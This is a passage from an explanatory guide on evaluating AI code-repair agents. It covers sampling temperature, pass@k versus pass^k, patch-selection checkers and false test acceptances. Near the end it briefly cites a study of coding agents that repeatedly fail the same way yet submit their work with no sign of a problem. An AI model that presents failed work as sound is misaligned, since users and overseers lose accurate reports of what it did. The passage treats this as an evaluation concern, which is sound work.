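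After finding that no single temperature suited both flaws, Pearce and colleagues pooled five temperatures in their next experiments. They requested ten programs at each, so most results are counts out of at most 50. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can repair a flaw at all, which was their main question, but the counts don't show which temperature worked. The ten programs from temperature 0 are also probably near-copies, so the 50 programs amount to fewer than 50 separate tries.

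Pooling samples across temperatures causes more trouble when it is done for only one side of a comparison. For the vulnerability-repair tool VulKey, Li and colleagues drew ten samples for each of ten repair hints, all at temperature 1.0. For the StarCoder model without hints, they drew ten samples at each of ten temperatures. Both sides had 100 samples, but VulKey's lead of 7.6 points could reflect the hints, the temperatures or both. The mix of temperatures might have hurt StarCoder, since the low ones would have produced more duplicates, or helped it by suiting a wider range of bugs.

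The hints probably account for at least part of the lead. When Li and colleagues removed either half of each hint, VulKey's score fell from 31.5% to about 27%, and they don't report changing the temperature for that test. A cleaner comparison would also have included 100 StarCoder samples at a temperature of 1.0.

Evaluators who pool results across temperatures should also report the results for each temperature separately. A pooled score fairly describes only a system that mixes temperatures in actual use, and any system compared with it should get the same number of attempts and the same chance to mix temperatures.

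### Choosing the temperature on the test set

If an evaluator tries several temperatures on a benchmark and reports the best score, that score will be too high on average, just as the best of several identical runs would be. For example, if six temperatures are equally good and each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will typically exceed the true average by about 1.9 points. Repeating the run at the chosen temperature and reporting only the new score removes this error. A second error remains because the temperature may suit these particular tasks better than others.

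Chen and colleagues chose temperatures this way for models they compared with Codex, taking the best result on HumanEval itself from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and two for GPT-J. This favoured GPT-Neo and GPT-J, but the effect is too small to matter when Codex scores 28.8% and GPT-J 11.6%, though it would matter in a comparison decided by 2 points. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues describe their settings as recommended ones, but their main results for both GPT models are identical to those from each model's best temperature on the same bugs.

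The solution is to choose the temperature on separate tasks. Li, Cao and colleagues chose their settings on one version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark and took their final scores from 511 problems in another, non-overlapping version. Each system in a comparison should get the same amount of tuning, using the same k as the final score. Tuning a new tool over ten temperatures while leaving its competitor at the default would give the new tool an unfair advantage.

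### When a paper doesn't state the temperature

Donato and colleagues note that studies often omit both the model's settings and the number of repetitions. Readers then can't reproduce the scores or tell whether two papers' results differ because of the models or the settings. Two papers could correctly report different scores for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, such as 34% and 19%.

A usable report gives the temperature and top-p as numbers, the number of attempts at each setting, and how the evaluator chose them. Writing "default settings" isn't enough, because defaults differ between services and can change. Donato and colleagues report that the default temperature for GPT-4o was 0.8 when they ran their study. Some newer OpenAI models accept only 1.

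### Reasoning models with a fixed temperature

Many current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, no longer let users choose the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documents a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. The model requires the temperature to be 1.0 or unset, and top-p to be at least 0.99 if the user sets it. A user in the OpenAI community forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes the error that a GPT-5 model returned for a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Some later models in the GPT-5 series accept a temperature only when reasoning is switched off.

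OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, so an old evaluation script that sends 0 will still run, with no error message to alert the evaluator. The script's log will record a temperature of 0 that the model never used, and the same wrong temperature may be published with the score. Evaluators should check the documentation for the exact model version and report when the temperature is fixed.

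When the temperature is fixed, evaluators can't use one setting for pass@1 and another for pass@100, as was done for Codex. To get more varied attempts, they have to change something else, such as the prompt, as VulKey does with its ten hints. Users can still set the effort level, which controls how much reasoning a model does. The effort level belongs in the report alongside the number of attempts, because a model's scores at different effort levels are no more comparable than its scores at different temperatures.

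## Judging reliability from several attempts

pass@1 is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether a system succeeds on the same tasks every time. Suppose system A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while system B solves every task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but five attempts at each task give very different results:

| System | One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | All five succeed (pass^5) |
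|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

For B, the chance that five attempts at a task all fail is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and the chance that they all succeed is the same. Users can learn which kinds of bug A repairs and give it those bugs, with little need to check its patches. They have to check every patch from B, but if they can do that well, a few attempts will get them a repair for almost any bug.

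### Estimating pass^k

pass^k is the chance, averaged over tasks, that all k independent attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer service agents. In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight, and the agent has to follow the company's rules and leave its database in the right state. A company gets the same request from many customers in different words, so an agent that handles it correctly only half the time is of little use.

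The estimator works like the one for pass@k, but counts the groups in which every attempt succeeds. If the tests accept c of n attempts,

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, if eight of ten attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. If fewer than k attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.

Milletarì and Kundu show that the simpler formula (c/n)ᵏ overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same success several times. If the true chance of success is 0.8, pass^5 is 0.33, but with ten attempts the simpler formula averages 0.41. The equivalent formula for pass@k gives results that are too low, so an evaluator who used both would underestimate the gap between the two scores.

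As with pass@k, the evaluator should compute the score for each task before averaging, because a model's reliability can vary widely between tasks. In the first τ-bench results, the 2024 model GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

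Success in every attempt doesn't prove that a system always solves a task. A system that solves a task 87% of the time will succeed in all five attempts about half the time. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, reports pass^5 from exactly five runs, so each task counts as 1 or 0. More runs would give a more precise estimate of pass^5.

### Measured gaps between pass@k and pass^k

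The ten-run study by Bjarnason and colleagues reports both scores for agents on SWE-bench Verified. These results are at the models' suggested temperatures:

| Model and scaffold | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 minus pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% | 37.4 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 27.1 points |

The last column is the share of tasks on which five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. Both agents fall between systems A and B. If DeepSWE-preview had found every task equally hard, its pass@1 of 34.4% would have implied a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. If it had solved some tasks on every attempt and the rest on none, all three scores would have been 34.4%.

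Bjarnason and colleagues say in their introduction and conclusion that the gap between best-case and worst-case performance reaches 24.9 points. Their results section shows that the 24.9 points are the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The gap from pass^5 to pass@5 is larger, as both rows of the table show.

Two models with the same pass@1 can also differ in practice, though less than A and B do. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested three coding agents on game programming tasks, with three attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both had a pass@1 of 34.7%. The published percentages imply that there were 72 tasks, and make it possible to work out how often each model solved them:

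| Model | Never solved | Solved once | Solved twice | Solved three times | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 48.6% | 22.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 51.4% | 15.3% |

GLM-5.2 had more tasks that it solved in all three attempts (pass^3), and Kimi-K3 had slightly more that it solved at least once. The pass^3 difference is only five tasks, so it could be due to chance.

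The gap is also large for stronger models. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganising code. Pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar pass@1 scores, 34.9% and 31.6%, but Opus solved 22.9% of the tasks in all three attempts and Sonnet only 14.4%.

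A language model graded part of this work, which could have added variation. But when Raghavendra and colleagues had the model grade the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the grading criteria, so most of the gap probably comes from the agents. None of the tasks were bug repairs, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

A published pass@1 can mislead readers who don't know which attempts it includes. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build visual software, GPT-6-Astra has a pass@1 of 37.9% on game tasks and a pass^3 of 34.5%. The small gap makes the model look very consistent, but the pass@1 covers only the first attempt, which was the worst of the three or close to it. The model solved ten of the 29 tasks in all three attempts and eight others in one or two, so its average over the three attempts must be between 44% and 53%.

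A larger discrepancy can mean that the attempts were not true repeats. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max solved 685 of about 3,000 tasks in a full run, which appears to be the first of three attempts. The three attempts produced 1,422 successes in total, so the other two averaged only about 370. Chance can't explain such a large drop. Perhaps not every task got all three attempts, or the conditions changed. Both estimators assume that the attempts are interchangeable, so an evaluator should compare the runs' scores before pooling them.

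Training can improve pass@1 and pass^k without much effect on pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on 507 tasks from five business settings. The average success rate rose in all five, by 4 to 15 points, and the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose too. But pass@20 barely changed, so pass@20 alone would not have shown the improvement. The model had mostly become more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

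### Choosing one patch from several

DeepSWE-preview has a pass@5 of 52.9%, meaning it writes at least one accepted patch in five attempts for about half the tasks. Users benefit from the extra attempts only if something picks out the right patch. Picking one of the five at random would lower the success rate to the pass@1 of 34.4%.

In the early Codex results, the score depended heavily on how one sample was chosen from many. With 100 samples per problem, picking the one with the highest average log-probability raised Codex-S's HumanEval score from 37.7% to 44.5%. Picking a correct sample whenever there was one raised it to 77.5%, so picking by log-probability achieved about a sixth of the possible gain.

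Voting, or choosing the most common answer, can fall just as far short. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older small model, produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems in the MATH benchmark when given enough samples, but voting solved only about 43%. Voting is also harder to apply to patches, because two equivalent repairs may have different text.

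Another option is to have a model write tests for the issue and discard the patches that fail them. SWT-Bench, a paper that introduces a benchmark for generated tests, reports that such a filter had a precision of 47.8%, meaning that just under half the patches it kept were right by the benchmark's tests. Its recall was 20%, so it discarded four-fifths of the right patches.

Some pickers score each patch and choose the one with the highest score. Iyengar found that pooling results from many tasks can make such a picker look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a right patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when they came from the same task. Only the same-task figure matters to someone choosing between patches for one bug. Patches for easy tasks tended to get higher scores, which helps in the first comparison but not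 in the second.

Iyengar also derives a formula for how often a picker submits a correct patch. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct patch with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system makes N attempts and picks at random among the accepted patches. If the checker accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

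1. One attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = pt.
2. It is accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f.
3. At least one of N attempts is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.
4. An accepted patch is right with probability a/s, so

P(right patch) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More attempts bring the last factor closer to 1 but don't change a/s, so a/s is the highest success rate the system can reach on that task. For example, suppose 30% of attempts at a task are right. A strict checker accepts 50% of right patches and 11% of wrong ones, while a lenient checker accepts 76% and 26%. These rates are close to the averages that Lu and colleagues measured for tests written by GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

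| Attempts | Perfect checker (pass@k) | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 66% | 56% |

The lenient checker does better with few attempts, because the strict one often leaves nothing to submit. With 20 attempts, the strict checker does better, because it can reject some good patches and still have others to submit. Both remain far below pass@20.

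The results could be worse in practice. A system usually writes one set of tests per task and uses it for every candidate patch. If those tests check for something the issue doesn't require, every correct patch may fail, however many attempts the system makes.

Adding judges doesn't always help either. On MATH-500, a smaller version of MATH, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language models Iyengar used as judges. A majority vote lowers a/s whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This condition held on MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA.

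Iyengar recommends measuring the generator and the checker in a small trial with known answers, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, and then using the formula to plan the number of attempts. In tests on new tasks, this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule it was compared with lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### How false acceptances build up

A larger k makes it more likely that a wrong patch will pass the tests. Suppose a system can't solve a task, but 5% of its attempts produce a wrong patch that passes the tests. The task counts as solved 5% of the time at pass@1, 22.6% of the time at pass@5 (1 − 0.95⁵) and 99.4% of the time at pass@100.

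A benchmark of 100 tasks shows what this does to a score. Assume the system can solve 60 of them, with a right patch in 90% of attempts and a rejected one in the rest. The other 40 are beyond it, with the same 5% of false acceptances. The system submits the first patch that passes. The last two columns give each right patch a value of 1 and subtract the cost of each wrong one:

| Attempts allowed | Right patches | Wrong patches | Tasks counted as solved | Net value if a wrong patch costs 1 | Net value if it costs 4 |
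|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 59.4 | 3.9 | 63.3 | 55.5 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 85.7 | 34.3 | −42.6 |

Going from two attempts to 20 raises the score from 63 to 86, but almost all of the increase comes from wrong patches. Even without counting computing time, two attempts are best if a wrong patch does as much harm as a right one does good, and one is best if it does four times as much harm.

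Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real samples. They drew 200 solutions per HumanEval problem from several models, accepted the first one that passed the original tests, and checked it against the much larger EvalPlus test suite. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems in a few attempts, and accepted solutions to the remaining hard problems were more likely to be wrong.

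When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. At that ratio, accepted solutions have to be right more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The models are old and the ratio is an assumption, so an evaluator would need to redo the calculation with current error rates and a realistic estimate of the harm from a wrong patch.

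Stroebl and colleagues also found that passing solutions from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. If a strong model is right in 90% of single attempts, and only 85% of a weak model's passing solutions are right, no number of attempts will let the weak model catch up. However, Iyengar found that wrong solutions from stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. Strong models still had the better record overall because they made fewer mistakes.

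Older repair tools had the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two of them, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching through more possible patches sometimes led to fewer correct repairs, because the tools found a wrong patch that passed before they reached the correct one.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, correct patches were concentrated among the first 30, which suggests that extra attempts tend to help early on. After that, each new patch increased the risk of accepting an incorrect one and rarely led to a new repair.

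pass^k is much less sensitive to occasional false acceptances. With a 5% chance per attempt, five in a row would happen about three times in ten million. But it offers no protection if the system keeps making a mistake that the tests miss. If a system repaired the bounds check from the first section with `index == size` every time, the thin test suite would accept every patch, and pass^5 would be 100%.

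False rejections affect pass^k more than pass@k. If flaky tests reject a correct patch 5% of the time, a system that always writes correct patches will have a pass^5 of only 77% but a pass@5 of almost exactly 100%. An evaluator should therefore rerun the tests on patches that failed in some runs and passed in others before blaming the agent for a low pass^k.

### When to use pass@k and when to use pass^k

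pass@k suits cases where checking is cheap and trustworthy. The clearest example is a formal proof, since a proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts without accepting a wrong one, as Stroebl and colleagues note. Security researchers who have a reliable exploit test and good functional tests come close to this. So does a developer who is willing to read three patches and can recognise the right one. For that developer the relevant score is pass@3, and a pass@100 would be misleading.

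pass@k is also useful for finding out whether a model can solve a task at all. Someone collecting training data may need only one success per task, and *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* describes keeping successful attempts for this purpose. Even then, more attempts may not help with every kind of task. Three attempts left 20 of that benchmark's 46 groups of tasks without a single success.

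pass^k is more informative when an agent works unattended and nobody will notice a bad result in time to try again. The *BC-Bench* evaluation reports pass^5 for bug fixing and deliberately leaves out pass@k, because success after repeated retries doesn't match how its developers expect people to use the agents.

Bug repair differs from customer service, however, because a developer seldom needs the same bug fixed five times. If an agent makes one attempt at each of many different bugs, the share it repairs is pass@1. A high pass^k indicates that the agent handles many kinds of task dependably enough to need little supervision. Pass^k applies most directly to near-identical jobs, such as making the same small change in hundreds of repositories.

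Pass^5 also differs from the chance of repairing five different bugs in a row. If the bugs are chosen at random, that chance depends only on pass@1. It is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, for both system A and system B, although A's pass^5 is 50%.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores. An evaluator who has already made several runs can calculate all of them from the same verdicts. Reporting the number of successes for each task is even more useful, because readers can then compute the scores for the k that suits their use.

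### Severity, consistent errors and other kinds of task

Both scores count every failed patch the same, whether it leaves a bug unchanged or deletes a security check, although the second could do far more damage. Two agents with the same pass^5 could therefore pose very different risks. An evaluator has to read the failed patches or run tests for particular kinds of harm to compare those risks.

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Milletarì and Kundu cite, also includes robustness, predictability and safety. An agent that solves a task in all five attempts could still fail when a user words the issue differently, or give no warning when it is likely to be wrong, and repeating an identical prompt would not reveal either problem.

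An agent can also be consistently wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that fail in the same way on repeated runs and submit their work with no sign of a problem. A team that judged such an agent by whether its five patches agreed would rate it highly reliable.

A high score on one kind of task also does not guarantee success on another. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 51.6% of attempts at Python tasks but only 17.5% of attempts at C and C++ tasks. Most of the repair results in this section come from SWE-bench Verified, which contains only Python projects, so a team working in C++ would need to run its own repeated trials.
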